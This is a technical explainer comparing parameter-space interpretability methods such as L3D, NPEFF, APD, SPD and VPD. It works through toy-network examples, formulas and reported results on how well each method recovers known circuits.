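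When directions overlap, the impact score and the intervention can disagree, because the score comes from V_in, the intervention uses V_out, and nothing requires the two to match. Suppose there are only two parameters, the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient on some input is exactly (0.6, 0.8). The best reconstruction uses only the second direction, so a well-trained V_in gives the first an impact of zero. Yet a small step along the first direction still changes the divergence, with a slope of 0.6. An impact score of zero therefore shows only that L3D can reconstruct the gradient without that direction, not that the direction is inactive. Chrisman and colleagues expect real circuits to overlap in parameter space, so this is probably not rare.

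### Directions are not pieces of the weights

In the two-path network, the first path has the weights (2, 1), but its direction is proportional to (1, 2) because the direction is the change in weights that alters the path's output fastest. L3D does not require its directions to add up to the network's weights, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues require this of their components.

This makes it unclear what removing a direction would mean. On the input (1, 0), a step of δ along v₁ gives

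y = 2 + √5 δ + 0.4δ².

The output reaches zero at δ ≈ −1.12, where b₁ is zero but a₁ is still 1.5. At δ = −2 the output is about −0.87, so the path is active again, with the opposite sign. Chrisman and colleagues turned off a computation in their simplest toy model by moving far enough, but they say this is less straightforward when the loss landscape is more complex.

The directions also depend on which parameters the network uses to compute its function. Rescaling a₁ to 4 and b₁ to ½ leaves every output unchanged, but it makes the first path's direction proportional to (½, 4) and increases that path's entries. For the input (1, 1) with reference 2, the entry for path 1 rises from 6.71 to 12.09, while the entry for path 2 stays at 9.49. If L3D could keep only one entry, it would now keep path 1 instead of path 2.

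Gradients also respond to paths that the network never used, so L3D may learn a direction for a computation that never took place. The safest interpretation of an L3D direction is that it describes how outputs could change.

### Which way is up?

L3D doesn't determine the sign of a direction, because reversing both a column of V_out and the matching row of V_in produces two minus signs that cancel, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Step 4 and the impact score don't use signs either. So a positive δ might strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and one has to try it to find out.

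The sign of an entry doesn't help much, because it also depends on the reference. With the input (1, 0) and output 2, the entry for path 1 is negative if the reference is 3 and positive if the reference is 1. A direction that raises one word's probability on some inputs may also lower it on others.

Rosser (2026) found the same ambiguity in a related method, described in *Gradient Atoms*. He fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on 5,000 instructions and responses by training 2.2 million added weights. For each example, he computed the gradient of the training loss, which in effect uses the correct response as the reference. He then decomposed these gradients into 500 shared directions, or "atoms", using only a few for each example. Because the signs were arbitrary, he tested five atoms with both signs. The atom for writing code had the opposite sign from the one he expected from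 his convention.

Moving the parameters in opposite directions along an atom need not have equal and opposite effects either, so the trained network may not sit midway between two extremes of behavior. For the numbered-list atom, moving one way cut the share of responses with numbered lists from 58% to 8%, while moving the other way raised it only to 59%. For the bulleted-list atom, moving one way raised the share with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving the other way cut it to zero.

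Rosser's method also deals with part of the scaling problem. Before decomposing the gradients, it divides them by an estimate of how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so that equal steps change the loss by roughly equal amounts. It then rescales every example's gradient to the same length. L3D has no such step before it selects entries, so an input whose output is far from its reference can take up more of the selected entries.

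### NPEFF: factorising sensitivity instead of gradients

Two years before L3D, Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, decomposed a different object, which needs no reference output. The KL divergence from a network's own output has zero slope at the starting point, but it does curve upwards, and the curvature records how sensitive the prediction is to each parameter change. For a small change δ to the parameters (here a whole vector),

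D ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ.

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix for the input x. Each possible answer y contributes the outer product of the gradient of log p(y|x) with itself, and F(x) is the average of these matrices, weighted by the network's probabilities p(y|x).

Matena and Raffel write the matrix for each input as a mixture of shared components:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Each hⱼ is a parameter direction, and the coefficient Wᵢⱼ (not a network weight) gives its importance for input i. The method first scales the matrices to the same overall size, because otherwise the components tended to describe outliers. It then alternates between improving the coefficients and the directions.

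Substituting this into the formula for D shows why the coefficients must not be negative. The predicted change becomes

D ≈ ½ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (hⱼ · δ)²,

up to the scaling. Each component adds some disruption or none. If one of two perpendicular components had a coefficient of −1, a step of length 1 along it would give a predicted divergence of −½, which is impossible. Negative coefficients would also let two similar components cancel, so a component could have a large coefficient on an input whose output it barely affects. L3D allows this, since its entries can have either sign. NPEFF's coefficients are easier to read as shares of a total.

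Non-negativity doesn't determine the sign of the directions, because hhᵀ is the same for h and −h. When Matena and Raffel test a component by changing the parameters, they try both signs and report the larger effect.

A version of NPEFF that needs less computation keeps only the diagonal of each matrix, with one sensitivity per parameter. It loses the relations between parameters, which distinguish a direction from a list of weights. On the first path of the two-path network, the change (2, −1) leaves the output the same to first order because the effects of the two weights cancel. The full matrix captures this cancellation, but the diagonal version predicts a large effect.

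In a revised version of their paper, Matena and Raffel tested what is lost by using gradients instead of Fisher matrices. They ran the same factorisation on the gradient of only the network's predicted answer. They then measured the share of components whose 16 strongest examples all had the same correct label but not the same prediction. Such a component suggests an influence that was relevant to the task but was sometimes outweighed by others. On film reviews with two possible labels, the share was 15.0% with Fisher matrices and 14.6% with gradients. On a task with 150 labels, it was 20.5% with Fisher matrices and 1.8% with gradients. When there are many possible answers, the gradient of the predicted one misses most of what influences the rest.

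L3D may be less affected by this than the gradient version of NPEFF, because each random reference weights the outputs differently. With many references, L3D should detect influences on answers the network did not give.

Singular value decomposition of gradients, which allows negative coefficients, found hardly any such components: 1.4% on the film reviews and 0.2% on the larger task. This is only weak evidence in favor of requiring non-negative coefficients, because the method also forces its directions to be at right angles.

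The evidence from NPEFF on recurrence is mixed. Different random starting points produced substantially similar components, but when Matena and Raffel allowed more components, general ones tended to split into several specific ones, so the number of components partly reflects the researcher's choice. They warn against treating a component as a specific algorithm just because its top examples have something in common. Their experiments with parameter changes support a causal link between directions and examples, but do not show how the network gets its answers. Chrisman and colleagues have a similar worry about L3D, asking whether a circuit is any more informative than the features it computes if we can only describe its end results.

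### From small steps to large ones

A gradient describes the effect of an infinitely small parameter change, but controlling a network requires larger changes. L3D assumes that the gradient predicts the effects of these larger changes well. NPEFF's formula for the KL divergence is likewise exact only as the size of the change approaches zero.

Chrisman and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising" that local approximations work as well as they do, and give three reasons to rely on them. First, researchers have found activations that change a model's output by using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another input. Second, steering vectors, which are differences between the activations on two inputs, can push a model towards a behaviour when added to its activations, even at a larger size than the original difference. Third,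 Chrisman and colleagues suspect that large models have more parameters than they need, which would make the region around the trained weights wide and flat, so that local estimates hold over larger changes to the weights.

The first two reasons concern activations, and parameters can behave differently. In the two-path network, the output is exactly proportional to the first hidden neuron's activation when only that neuron is on. But a step along v₁ changes two weights that multiply each other, which produces the 0.4δ² term. Deeper networks multiply more weights together, so the estimate can be less accurate.

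The assumption can also fail for directions that start out inactive. On the input (1, −1), v₂ has an impact score of zero, but a step of −2 along it switches on the second path, as a negative a₂ did, and raises the output from 2 to about 4.1.

Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that some directions may be highly non-convex, meaning that the slope at the start is a poor guide to the shape further out. They hope random references will average out the effects. This seems unlikely to help, because every gradient is still measured at the same weights W₀. Changing the reference changes which outputs the gradient concerns, but adds no information about the network at other weights. They also propose studying the reconstruction error to measure the method's limits. That would show which gradients the directions fail to capture, but a set of directions could reconstruct every gradient perfectly and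 still be misleading at larger steps.

They also question whether L3D would work on future models. A different training method might pack circuits so tightly that they interfere heavily and few directions are inactive on any given input. L3D would then lose the degeneracy it depends on.

The experimental evidence on whether gradient size reflects a component's importance is mixed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared gradient size with the effect of ablation for the 20 components of small transformers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 on reversing sequences, where 1 would mean the same ranking. On sorting, it was 0.27, and in one training run it was slightly negative. The models were small, and the study used the overall size of the gradient, not L3D's directions, but it shows that a component with a small gradient can still be essential.

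*Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that gradients estimate the effects of ablation reasonably well but become unreliable when they are very small, for example when the network is almost certain of its answer. Whether L3D has this problem depends on the order of the two outputs in the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. The gradient vanishes as the network approaches certainty if the network's own output comes first, but not if the reference comes first.

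Rosser's results are more encouraging because all five atoms changed the intended behaviour in at least one direction at steps large enough to matter. But only 43 of the 500 atoms came from examples with even modestly similar gradients, and he considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures. The atom for yes/no answers also made the model incoherent at large steps.

In the bulleted-list test, only about 60 of the 100 questions naturally invited a list. If the 94% covers all 100, at least 34 or so of the neutral questions must also have received one. So a gradient direction can still have a strong effect over a large step without remaining selective.

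*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* responds to these problems by ablating components directly instead of estimating the effect of ablating them. It replaces gradient-based scores with a learned prediction of how far each component can be ablated on a given input.

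## Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed

L3D's directions don't have to add up to the network. Another family of methods starts from the trained weights and divides them, so that each part is a piece of what the network already contains. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for the parts:

- They add up to the original weights.
- Few of them are needed on any one input.
- Any selection of parts that includes the needed ones reproduces the network's output on that input.
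- Each part is simple, meaning that it involves as little computational machinery as possible.

Each requirement rules out something the others would allow. Treating the whole network as a single part meets the first three requirements and fails only on simplicity. Single neurons are simple and add up to the right weights, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that a neuron-by-neuron description is needlessly long. Parts that don't add up to the weights could produce the same output through a different computation, since different weights can give the same behaviour.

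The list is based on the idea that the best description of a network is the shortest accurate one. The requirements can conflict, so whoever runs the method has to decide how much each one counts.

### Full-size parts chosen by gradient

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dates from January 2025. Each of its components is a vector with an entry for every weight in the network, so a single component can spread over several neurons, attention heads or layers. Training repeats three steps:

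1. Run the original network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to each output.
2. Keep only the components with the largest estimates, k per input on average, and run the network again with their sum as its weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this output moves closer to the original one, the sum of all components moves closer to the original weights, and the matrices inside the active components have a lower rank.

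The third step sometimes also matches activations inside the network. Otherwise the components might learn to produce the right output by a different route.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* lists three problems with APD. The most obvious is memory, because every component is as large as the network. Bushnaq and colleagues later gave their method 38,912 components for the four-layer language model with 28 million weights. Storing that many components at full size would take about 1.1 trillion numbers.

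APD also needs a value for k, so the researcher has to say how many components an input uses before knowing what the components are. Even in toy models, APD found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

The remaining problem is that the gradient estimate can misstate how much a component contributes. For a single output, the estimate amounts to the dot product of the component and the gradient. In the two-path network with weights (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) = (2, 1, 1, 3), the component for the first path is (2, 1, 0, 0). On the input (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 2, 0, 0), so the estimated contribution is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. But removing the path lowers the output by only 2, from 2 to 0.

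The estimate is twice as large as it should be because removal shrinks two weights that multiply each other. In a chain of ten such weights, it would be ten times too large. A ranking based on these estimates therefore places components that run through many layers above equally important ones that run through few.

### Causal importance and random ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, addresses all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, which take much less memory to store. From the sizes Bushnaq and colleagues list, I estimate that their 38,912 components take about 121 million numbers.

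SPD also replaces k and the gradient estimate with causal importance, a score g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Removing a component wholly or partly should leave the output unchanged if g = 0, but the component has to stay if g = 1. Each component has a very small neural network that predicts g from one number, the amount of the component's read direction present in the current activations.

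To train these scores, SPD multiplies every component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)z,

where z is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each component. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The reconstruction loss is the average divergence between the original output and the output with masked weights W′:

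L_recon = average of D(f(x, W), f(x, W′)).

For example, the two-path network has four rank-one components, one for each weight. On the input (1, 1) its output is 5. Suppose the scores for a₁, b₁ and a₂ are all 1, and consider different scores for b₂, whose weight is 3:

| Score g for b₂ | Possible masks | Possible outputs | Average squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
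| 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 3.8 to 5 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 2 to 5 | 3 | 9 |

If g = 0.6 and z = 0.5, for example, the mask is 0.8, the weight becomes 2.4 and the output is 4.4. Reducing such errors raises the score for b₂ towards 1. On the input (1, 0), the second path contributes nothing, so the output is 2 whatever the mask on b₂, and the score can fall to zero without adding error.

Training for reconstruction alone would never lower the importance scores, because reconstruction is perfect when every component has a score of 1 on every input. SPD therefore adds an importance penalty, the sum of gᵖ over all components, where g is a component's score. The later adversarial method lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty at the start and 0.76 at the end, so the penalty gradually becomes close to a count of the needed components.

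### Why every combination has to work

It is too easy to pass the simpler test of removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once and checking that the output stays the same.

In the earlier example of two cancelling parts, A adds 3 to the output and B subtracts 3. With masks m_A and m_B, together they contribute 3(m_A − m_B), which is zero whenever the masks are equal. But SPD draws the masks independently, so if a decomposition gives both parts a score of zero, the average squared error is 1.5. This error pushes the scores up until both components count as needed.

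The lookup table, in which every training input has its own made-up component, passes the easy test for a similar reason. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, y = 2x, and the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has a component of size 2 for each input, marked as needed only for that input. These add up to 6, so a leftover component of −4, never marked as needed, brings the total to the real weight of 2. On the input 1, that input's component alone gives the correct output, 2.

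| Components present on the input 1 | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2 | 2 |
| Its own, with the others at half strength | 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Its own and the one for the input 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Its own and the leftover | 2 − 4 = −2 | −2 |

The problem appears only when the unneeded components are varied separately. Scaling them all together, even halfway, never exposes it. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if they trained directly on the test that scales the components together, they could get almost perfect reconstruction without capturing any more of the network's computation.

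The stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another set accounts for the output on a second, the two sets together should work on both. But in the lookup table, combining the explanations for inputs 1 and 2 gives a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

Editing requires the same property. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, someone would remove the components needed for biology and keep the rest. This would remove only some of the components that aren't needed to answer a question about cooking. If the decomposition guarantees the same output only when all or none of the unneeded components are removed, the answer about cooking could change.

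### Searching for the worst ablation

Random masks measure the average damage, which can be far less than the worst case. Suppose 100 components each add 0.1 to an output, another 100 each subtract 0.1, and all 200 have a score of zero. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.4, because most of the effects still cancel. Removing only the 100 components that subtract changes it by 10.

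Bushnaq and colleagues found this kind of gap when they trained decompositions on random masks alone. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded components made the output a worse match than a random one. Their adversarial method of May 2026, abbreviated VPD, therefore adds a search for bad combinations. The search uses the gradient of the reconstruction loss to change the numbers z in the direction that increases the loss, keeping each z between 0 and 1. Training gives equal weight to the damage from random masks and from this search.

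An unrestricted search would reject decompositions that most people would accept. In the theory of circuits in superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise to the output. A search that can pick new masks for every input could keep the noise that pushes the output one way and remove the rest, as with the 200 components above.

A real fault differs from noise in having the same sign on different inputs. If each of the 200 effects is randomly positive on some inputs and negative on others, removing a fixed half of them changes a typical output by about 1. If the signs are always the same, one well-chosen set of masks changes every output by 10. VPD therefore limits how closely the search can fit a particular input. In evaluation, the search must use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts. In training, it carries its masks over from one batch to the next and makes only three small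 updates each time.

Nobody knows how strict the search should be. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing this on the ablations people would realistically want to perform. Their decomposition withstands short searches but not long ones.

VPD also fixes a weakness in the first requirement. SPD's components add up only approximately to the original weights, and the difference could contain something important. VPD treats this difference as one more component for each matrix, with its score fixed at zero. Random masks and the search can both remove it, so any computation left there would show up as reconstruction error. A further penalty keeps the difference small.

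The scores now come from one large network instead of many tiny ones. It takes as input the activations entering all 24 weight matrices at every position in the text, including positions after the one being scored. Including later positions is reasonable because a component's work at one word may matter only for a prediction several words later. But the dimensions in the paper imply that this network has about 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain. Even if the decomposition is simple, the rule for when each part is needed is inside a network that nobody has interpreted.

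### A rank-one component can do several jobs

SPD has no separate loss for simplicity, on the grounds that rank-one components of single matrices are already simple. This turned out not to be enough. If two rank-one components write to the same direction u, their sum is

u r₁ᵀ + u r₂ᵀ = u(r₁ + r₂)ᵀ,

which is still a rank-one matrix. The same happens if they read from the same direction and write to different ones.

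Suppose one circuit responds to legal text, another responds to baseball, and both write along u. If the two subjects never occur together, each input needs one component whether the circuits share a component or have their own, so the importance penalty does not favor splitting them. The 64 circuits of the ping-pong construction can end up as eight components in this way.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that some components in their decompositions took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the read direction and the other when they pointed against it.

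Their remedy is the penalty on frequently needed components. If component c has scores of 0 or 1 and is needed at s_c positions in a batch, the two penalties together are proportional to

Σ s_c + ½ Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

The first sum is the importance penalty and the second is the frequency penalty. If a merged component is needed at 1,000 positions, its importance penalty is 1,000 and its frequency penalty is 9,967 before halving. Splitting it into two components needed at 500 positions each leaves the importance penalty at 1,000 but reduces the frequency penalty to 8,969 before halving, so the split now lowers the total penalty.

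Splitting the component no longer lowers the penalty if the two circuits often occur together, because both new components then count as needed at the same positions. With these numbers, the threshold is about 80 shared positions out of 1,000. So the penalty separates circuits that rarely coincide, but can leave two circuits merged if they coincide even 10% of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the field still lacks a general measure of how simple a component is.

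The penalties also determine how small an effect counts as no effect. At VPD's settings, marking a component as needed at one more position raises the penalty by roughly 0.0013 if the component is already needed at 1,000 positions in the batch, and by about half that if it is needed at ten. Training tends to drop a component wherever keeping it reduces the divergence by less than it raises the penalty. For comparison, lowering a word's probability from 90% to 80% in a choice between two words gives a divergence of about 0.04.

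That is a fine tolerance for one component, but an input has thousands of unneeded components, and their effects can add up. Which components count as needed also depends partly on the settings. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could predict the level of detail at which each component starts to matter. The same decomposition could then give either a short, rough account of an output or a long, accurate one.

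### Joining components across layers

APD could in principle represent a circuit that spans several layers as a single component. With SPD and VPD, someone has to join the rank-one pieces afterwards. In the toy models studied with SPD, the correct groups were obvious. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote a clustering algorithm that looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

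cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + αRᵢ).

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is needed, and Rᵢ is the number of rank-one components in it. A group counts as needed at a position if any of its components is needed there. The term log₂ k is the number of bits needed to name one of the k groups, and αRᵢ is the description length of the group's contents. Merging two components means fewer groups to name when both are needed, but when only one is needed, the other is described unnecessarily.

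The algorithm starts with every component in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually one of the few pairs whose merger gives the lowest value of the objective. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the objective.

The result depends on α, which the researcher chooses. For two components that are needed equally often, and that coincide a share c of the time, merging lowers the cost if

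α < (c / (1 − c)) × (log₂ k) / 2.

With 10,000 groups, two groups merge if they coincide more than about 60% of the time at α = 10, or about 90% at α = 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because they found most rank-one components interpretable on their own. Their evidence about single components is therefore much stronger than their evidence about where a circuit begins and ends.

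The clustering also counts two components as coinciding only if both are needed at the same position in the text, which is a serious limitation for attention. For example, when an induction head continues a second "Harry" with "Potter", the component that forms the query, which determines what to look for, is needed at the second "Harry". The component that forms the key, which makes the earlier text findable, is needed at the first "Potter". If the two are never needed at the same position, c is zero and there is no basis for joining them, even though each is useless without the other.

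Grouping affects the cancellation argument too. Suppose A and B, which add and subtract 3, are two halves of one circuit. If we scale the circuit as a unit, its effect is zero at every strength, and it counts as unneeded. VPD scales the halves separately and counts both as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that clustering after training makes their test stricter than necessary, and don't know whether this matters in practice. Clustering during training would avoid the problem, but then an early grouping mistake could hide a real dependence.

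### Removing a part and moving along a direction

Removing a part tests it only at strengths between full and zero, while L3D measures how the output responds to a small step in either direction from the trained weights.

| | Removing a part θ | Moving along a direction v |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | W − (1 − m)θ, with m from 0 to 1 | W + δv |
| Size and sign | Fixed, because the parts add up to W | The researcher chooses δ, and the sign of v is arbitrary |
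| If the output stays the same | The network can do without the part on this input | Steps of this size along v don't matter on this input |
| Not tested | Strengthening the part beyond its trained size | Larger steps |

The two interventions can disagree either way. On the input (1, −1), a large enough step along the second path's direction switches on its hidden neuron and changes the output. Masks can't do this because they keep a₂ between 0 and 1. The part is therefore removable even though the direction is not harmless.

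A part can also be essential even though small steps along it don't change the output. For example, the function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ax) outputs 1 when a = 2 and x = 1. The output stays at 1 until a falls below 1, so the gradient with respect to a is zero, but setting a to 0 reduces the output to 0. A gradient method would therefore miss a part that an ablation method would find.

A successful removal is evidence of what the trained network needs, while a successful step along a gradient direction is evidence of what its output responds to. For control, this difference matters most when amplifying a circuit. VPD trains its components to be harmless on other inputs at strengths from zero to one. It doesn't test a strength of two, so a component that can be removed cleanly may still cause side effects if amplified.

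For a time, a technical detail in SPD let its masks fall slightly below zero, the lower end of this range. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that the negative masks made training unstable. When they stopped the masks at zero, they saw much less of the spurious splitting of components that SPD had shown under a high importance penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose combining the two approaches by expressing gradients in terms of components. On the input (1, 0), for example, a step of 0.1 times the gradient raises a₁ from 2 to 2.1 and b₁ from 1 to 1.2, which strengthens one part by 5% and the other by 20%. In a real network, some of a gradient would strengthen or weaken existing components, some would change what they read or write, and some would lie outside them and build something new. If the components are interpretable, this could give some idea of what a model learns at each training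 step.

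## Experiments on small networks whose circuits are known

To check whether a decomposition finds the right parts, researchers need networks whose parts they already know. They therefore train small networks on tasks made of separate pieces, decompose the networks, and compare the resulting parts with the pieces of the task.

Most of these networks receive a list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and perform the same operation on each, such as copying or squaring it. They have fewer neurons than numbers in the list, so the calculations for different numbers have to share neurons. In the tests below, each number is typically nonzero between 1% and 5% of the time.

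This recipe builds sparsity and recurrence into the task, because the jobs are unrelated and rarely occur together. Success therefore shows that a method can find separate circuits where they exist, but it is no evidence that language models contain any, since language is not a list of unrelated jobs. Failures are more informative, because a method that misses circuits under these conditions is unlikely to do better in a large model.

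### Gradient directions in four networks

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four networks, each with a new difficulty.

The simplest network is an autoencoder that must reproduce five input features after compressing them into two hidden dimensions. Only two directions can be at right angles in two dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If the directions are evenly spaced, like the corners of a pentagon, each feature leaks about 31% of its strength into each of its two neighbours (cos 72° ≈ 0.31). A ReLU at the output helps remove this leakage.

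Given five rank-one directions, L3D learned one for each feature, covering the weights that encode and decode it. These directions were almost exactly parallel to the network's own encoding directions. The reconstruction error was 19% of the gradient's length, which is only 3.6% of its squared length, the quantity people usually report as unexplained variance.

Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference on inputs where several features are present. The hidden activations are then a mixture of those features, so the gradient for the decoding weights points along the mixture, while each L3D direction points along a single feature. If each feature is present 5% of the time, about one in ten of the inputs with any features has more than one.

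In the autoencoder, features share activations, but each weight matters for only one feature. In the next network, the circuits share weights too. It has ten inputs, five hidden dimensions and ten outputs. Each output is a different weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3, so a weight leading to an output carries information about all ten inputs. L3D again learned one rank-one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%.

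To test these directions further, Chrisman and colleagues multiplied the weights along the main path through each one. The products correlated strongly with the 100 true coefficients (r² = 0.92). This result shows that L3D can separate circuits that overlap in the weights, although one could get much the same coefficients without looking inside the network, by feeding in one input at a time and reading the outputs. Some of the unexplained 8% of the variance may come from the network rather than from L3D, because five hidden dimensions probably can't represent ten arbitrary sums exactly, and the comparison uses the coefficients in the training data instead of those the network learned.

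Another network has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the five inputs in a group are always present or absent together. Chrisman and colleagues expected six circuits of rank five and gave L3D eight directions. Six of them each came to represent one group, and the other two went unused. Without the spare directions, training often got stuck.

The L3D paper calls it interesting that rank-one directions represented this network nearly as well as rank-five ones. This probably reflects L3D's limits more than the circuits' structure. A direction contributes a single number for each input, whatever its rank, so even a rank-five direction can capture only the common pattern in five values that vary independently. If each value is uniform between 0 and 1, that pattern accounts for 80% of their squared length, and a rank-one direction captures it just as well. So L3D found which inputs belong together,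 but this test can't show how complicated their circuit is.

These three networks are linear apart from their ReLUs, so gradients should describe them well. The last, harder network has four hidden layers of ten GELU neurons and computes the squares of five inputs between −1 and 1. L3D found one rank-two direction for each square, but the error was 32% of the length, or about 10% of the squared length.

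Chrisman and colleagues mostly blame the fixed 10% selection setting, which is restrictive with only five directions, and think this network needed at least 20%. A rough count supports them. An output can contribute to the gradient if it is nonzero on either the input or the reference. If each number is nonzero 5% of the time, this happens about 16 times in a batch of 32. L3D keeps 16 entries, so any batch with more than the average needs more entries than L3D keeps. The autoencoder had the same limit, but an absent feature there should contribute almost nothing, so a batch needs only about eight entries.

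They also decomposed the squares network into three, five, ten and fifteen rank-one directions. With three, L3D learned three of the squares and missed the other two. The error fell with more directions. A few of the additional directions went unused, and each one in use was still specific to one square.

That suggests one circuit can produce several gradient directions, but it doesn't show where the error came from, because keeping 10% of a longer list also lets L3D use more entries per input. Squaring may be such a circuit, since different neurons may handle negative and positive numbers. If one circuit can produce several directions, we can't count circuits by counting the directions L3D finds.

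### Moving the weights a finite distance

Chrisman and colleagues then moved the weights along each direction and ran the altered networks on 1,000 inputs. In the autoencoder, the output for the matching feature changed most, and the outputs for inputs with overlapping features changed a little. They could turn off the computation for one feature entirely by moving the weights far enough. The ReLU at the output probably makes this easier, because it turns every negative value into zero, so the step doesn't have to be exactly the right size.

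The squares network is a better test, since a slope measured at the trained weights could easily be wrong farther from them. A step along one direction strongly changed the matching square and barely changed the other four. Large steps began to change the other outputs too, but the ratio of intended to unintended change stayed very high. Chrisman and colleagues plot these results but don't give a number for the ratio.

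They also moved along two directions at once, and for the most part each output responded as if the other direction had not moved. This is something the gradient could not have told them. Moving by α along v₁ and by β along v₂ produces the two separate effects plus a joint effect of roughly

αβ v₁ᵀHv₂,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The gradient contains no information about H. In the earlier example f(x) = a·b·x, with both weights at zero, the joint effect was the only effect. In the squares network it was small for the pairs they tried.

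Chrisman and colleagues ran the single-step test partly to see whether inactive directions stay inactive further out, unlike the second path of the two-path network. The directions stayed inactive over a considerable distance.

So the experiment supports isolation as well as sparsity, at least in this network. But it had an unusually clear definition of an off-target effect, which was any change in the other four outputs. In a language model, all circuits contribute to the same next-token scores, and a change that is off-target for one purpose may be part of the intended effect for another.

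### Recovering the weights themselves

APD and SPD face a stricter test than L3D because their components should match the network's weights in size as well as direction. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* both measure this match on autoencoders. For each feature, they find the component whose column best aligns with the column of network weights that encodes the feature. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, and relative size is the length of the component's column divided by the length of the network's column. Both measures equal 1 for a perfect match.

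| Autoencoder | APD alignment | APD relative size | SPD alignment | SPD relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD's components point in the right directions but are 6% to 11% too small. This matters for control because removing the component for a feature would leave part of that feature's computation in place. The components still have to add up to the original weights, so whatever is missing from one must be in the others.

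The likely cause is APD's penalty for complexity, which falls whenever the numbers inside an active component get smaller. SPD instead penalises a component's causal importance, which doesn't depend on the size of those numbers.

The networks with an added identity matrix test for a different weakness. Researchers who decompose activations often find that a larger dictionary splits features into ever narrower ones. An identity matrix in the middle of the autoencoder could be split in the same way, because it passes every feature through unchanged and could be described as five copying operations or as 500. But it is a single operation that the network uses on every input.

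SPD could use up to 20 components for each matrix of the smaller network. It used five for the encoding matrix and two for the identity matrix, and the rest shrank to almost nothing. Two is the minimum, because a 2 × 2 identity matrix has rank two. Of all these experiments, this is the closest to a test of what a method does when there is nothing to separate, and SPD passed. But it didn't identify two special directions inside the matrix, because any two components that add up to the identity would have worked, as with the horizontal and diagonal splits described earlier.

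### Computation spread over neurons and layers

In a harder problem, a network with 50 ReLU neurons must compute y = x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. If each neuron handled only one input, the network would have to ignore half of the inputs. The trained network instead used several neurons for each input, and each neuron handled several inputs.

Starting with 130 components, APD found one for each of the 100 functions, and these components used roughly the same neurons as the trained network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* checks the components by removing half of them. The output barely changed when the components for the inputs currently present were kept, but the error was much larger when they were among those removed.

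The separation was imperfect, because some components also computed part of a second function, and removing them caused errors whenever the input for that function was present. Changing k, the number of components APD may use, reduced one fault but worsened another. With an average of 1.28 components per input, APD spread some functions over several components, while with an average of 1, more components computed two complete functions. The right number of components was known for this task, but it isn't known for a language model, so researchers could not tell which fault they had there.

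Both methods also worked on networks whose neurons are split between layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, APD found components that included neurons from both, although more components combined two functions than before. APD was less successful on deeper networks. SPD decomposed a three-layer network with 17 neurons per layer and 102 inputs, and closely recovered the weights for each of the 102 functions. In the two-layer network, SPD's components were slightly too strong for unknown reasons, and its results for both networks varied with the random starting point.

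### When the answer key is uncertain

The APD and SPD decompositions agreed for the input matrix of the 50 neurons but differed for the output matrix. APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 components that were all needed on almost every input, so they amount to a single component of rank 50.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argues that APD got this wrong because of a poor choice of k. SPD's answer does reproduce the original computation more cleanly, but the researchers had not known the right answer beforehand and thought both were possible. SPD also moves towards APD's answer when its importance penalty is too high, splitting the output matrix into about one component per function. The reconstruction error then rises, which is some reason to reject that setting. Even for a one-layer network, then, researchers had to judge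 between the two answers using the methods' own criteria.

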